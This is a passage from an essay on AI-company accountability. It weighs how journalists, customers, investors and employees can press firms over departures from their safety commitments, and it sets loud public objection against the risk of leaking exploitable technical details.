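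Newspapers need to take further care with leaked documents. They can report that a safeguard is missing without explaining how to exploit the gap, and they can ask the company which details would help an attacker. An editor shouldn't drop the story just because the company cites security in general terms, but it is reasonable for the company to ask the newspaper to remove an access key or the method behind an attack.

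Customers and investors can often get answers without making a public accusation. A large customer can ask for a test result before renewing a contract, and offer to keep it confidential. In 2024 OpenAI argued that the 92% of Fortune 500 companies using its tools would not do so if the tools were unsafe. That is weak evidence of safety, because a company can find a chatbot useful without checking whether the developer tests for catastrophic risks. But it suggests that customers have leverage if they choose to use it.

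Investors have a similar opportunity because OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. They can ask how often a company departed from its framework in the past year and who approved each exception. If the company refuses to answer, or its private answer contradicts its public statements, they should ask publicly.

### The case for loud objection, and its costs

Wiblin thinks AI companies need far more public pressure. He wants staff to object loudly and sometimes quit, journalists to uncover what the public has a right to know, and experts to explain exactly what a company has done wrong. He argues that this work has achieved a remarkable amount with modest effort, partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear losing employees and future recruits who come to see them as the "bad guys". He also thinks events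 may move too fast for legislation.

Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft federal bill after outside critics attacked it, which supports him to some extent. No court or regulator could have obtained that promise so quickly. The critics were objecting to a leaked policy proposal, so they did not have to prove misconduct or reveal a technical secret.

Going public risks more harm when the objection depends on secret information. A detailed account of a missing safeguard may help an attacker before the company can fix it. It may also make managers share less with their own safety staff, who would then be less likely to notice the next problem. Sagar makes a related argument about governments, which can't work well without trust among their members. Kumar and Santoro reply that harmful leaks don't make every leak unjustified. Both points are sound, and they favour disclosing that the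 company has departed from a safety commitment while leaving out the technical details.

Public fatigue is harder to measure, but people had evidently not stopped listening by September. Robinson opened his essay by admitting that resigning from an AI company with a warning had become "something of a cliché", yet Coxon's warning a month earlier had reached an enormous audience. Within days Dario Amodei proposed slowing frontier development, and Tom's Hardware reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Mowshowitz credits Coxon with tipping opinion, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. The greater danger may be that people pay attention only to dramatic predictions and overlook narrow complaints, such as one about a missing test.

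Loud criticism, like counting incidents, can discourage candour. Hubinger volunteered that his company had no plan for one of its hardest problems. Critics who want more admissions like that should credit the disclosure and direct criticism at the problem.

Wiblin's advice is therefore easiest to accept when applied to staff who object openly inside the company and to outsiders who work from public documents. An employee who objects loudly at a company meeting, with colleagues who agree, puts pressure on managers without leaking anything or giving up the ability to object again.
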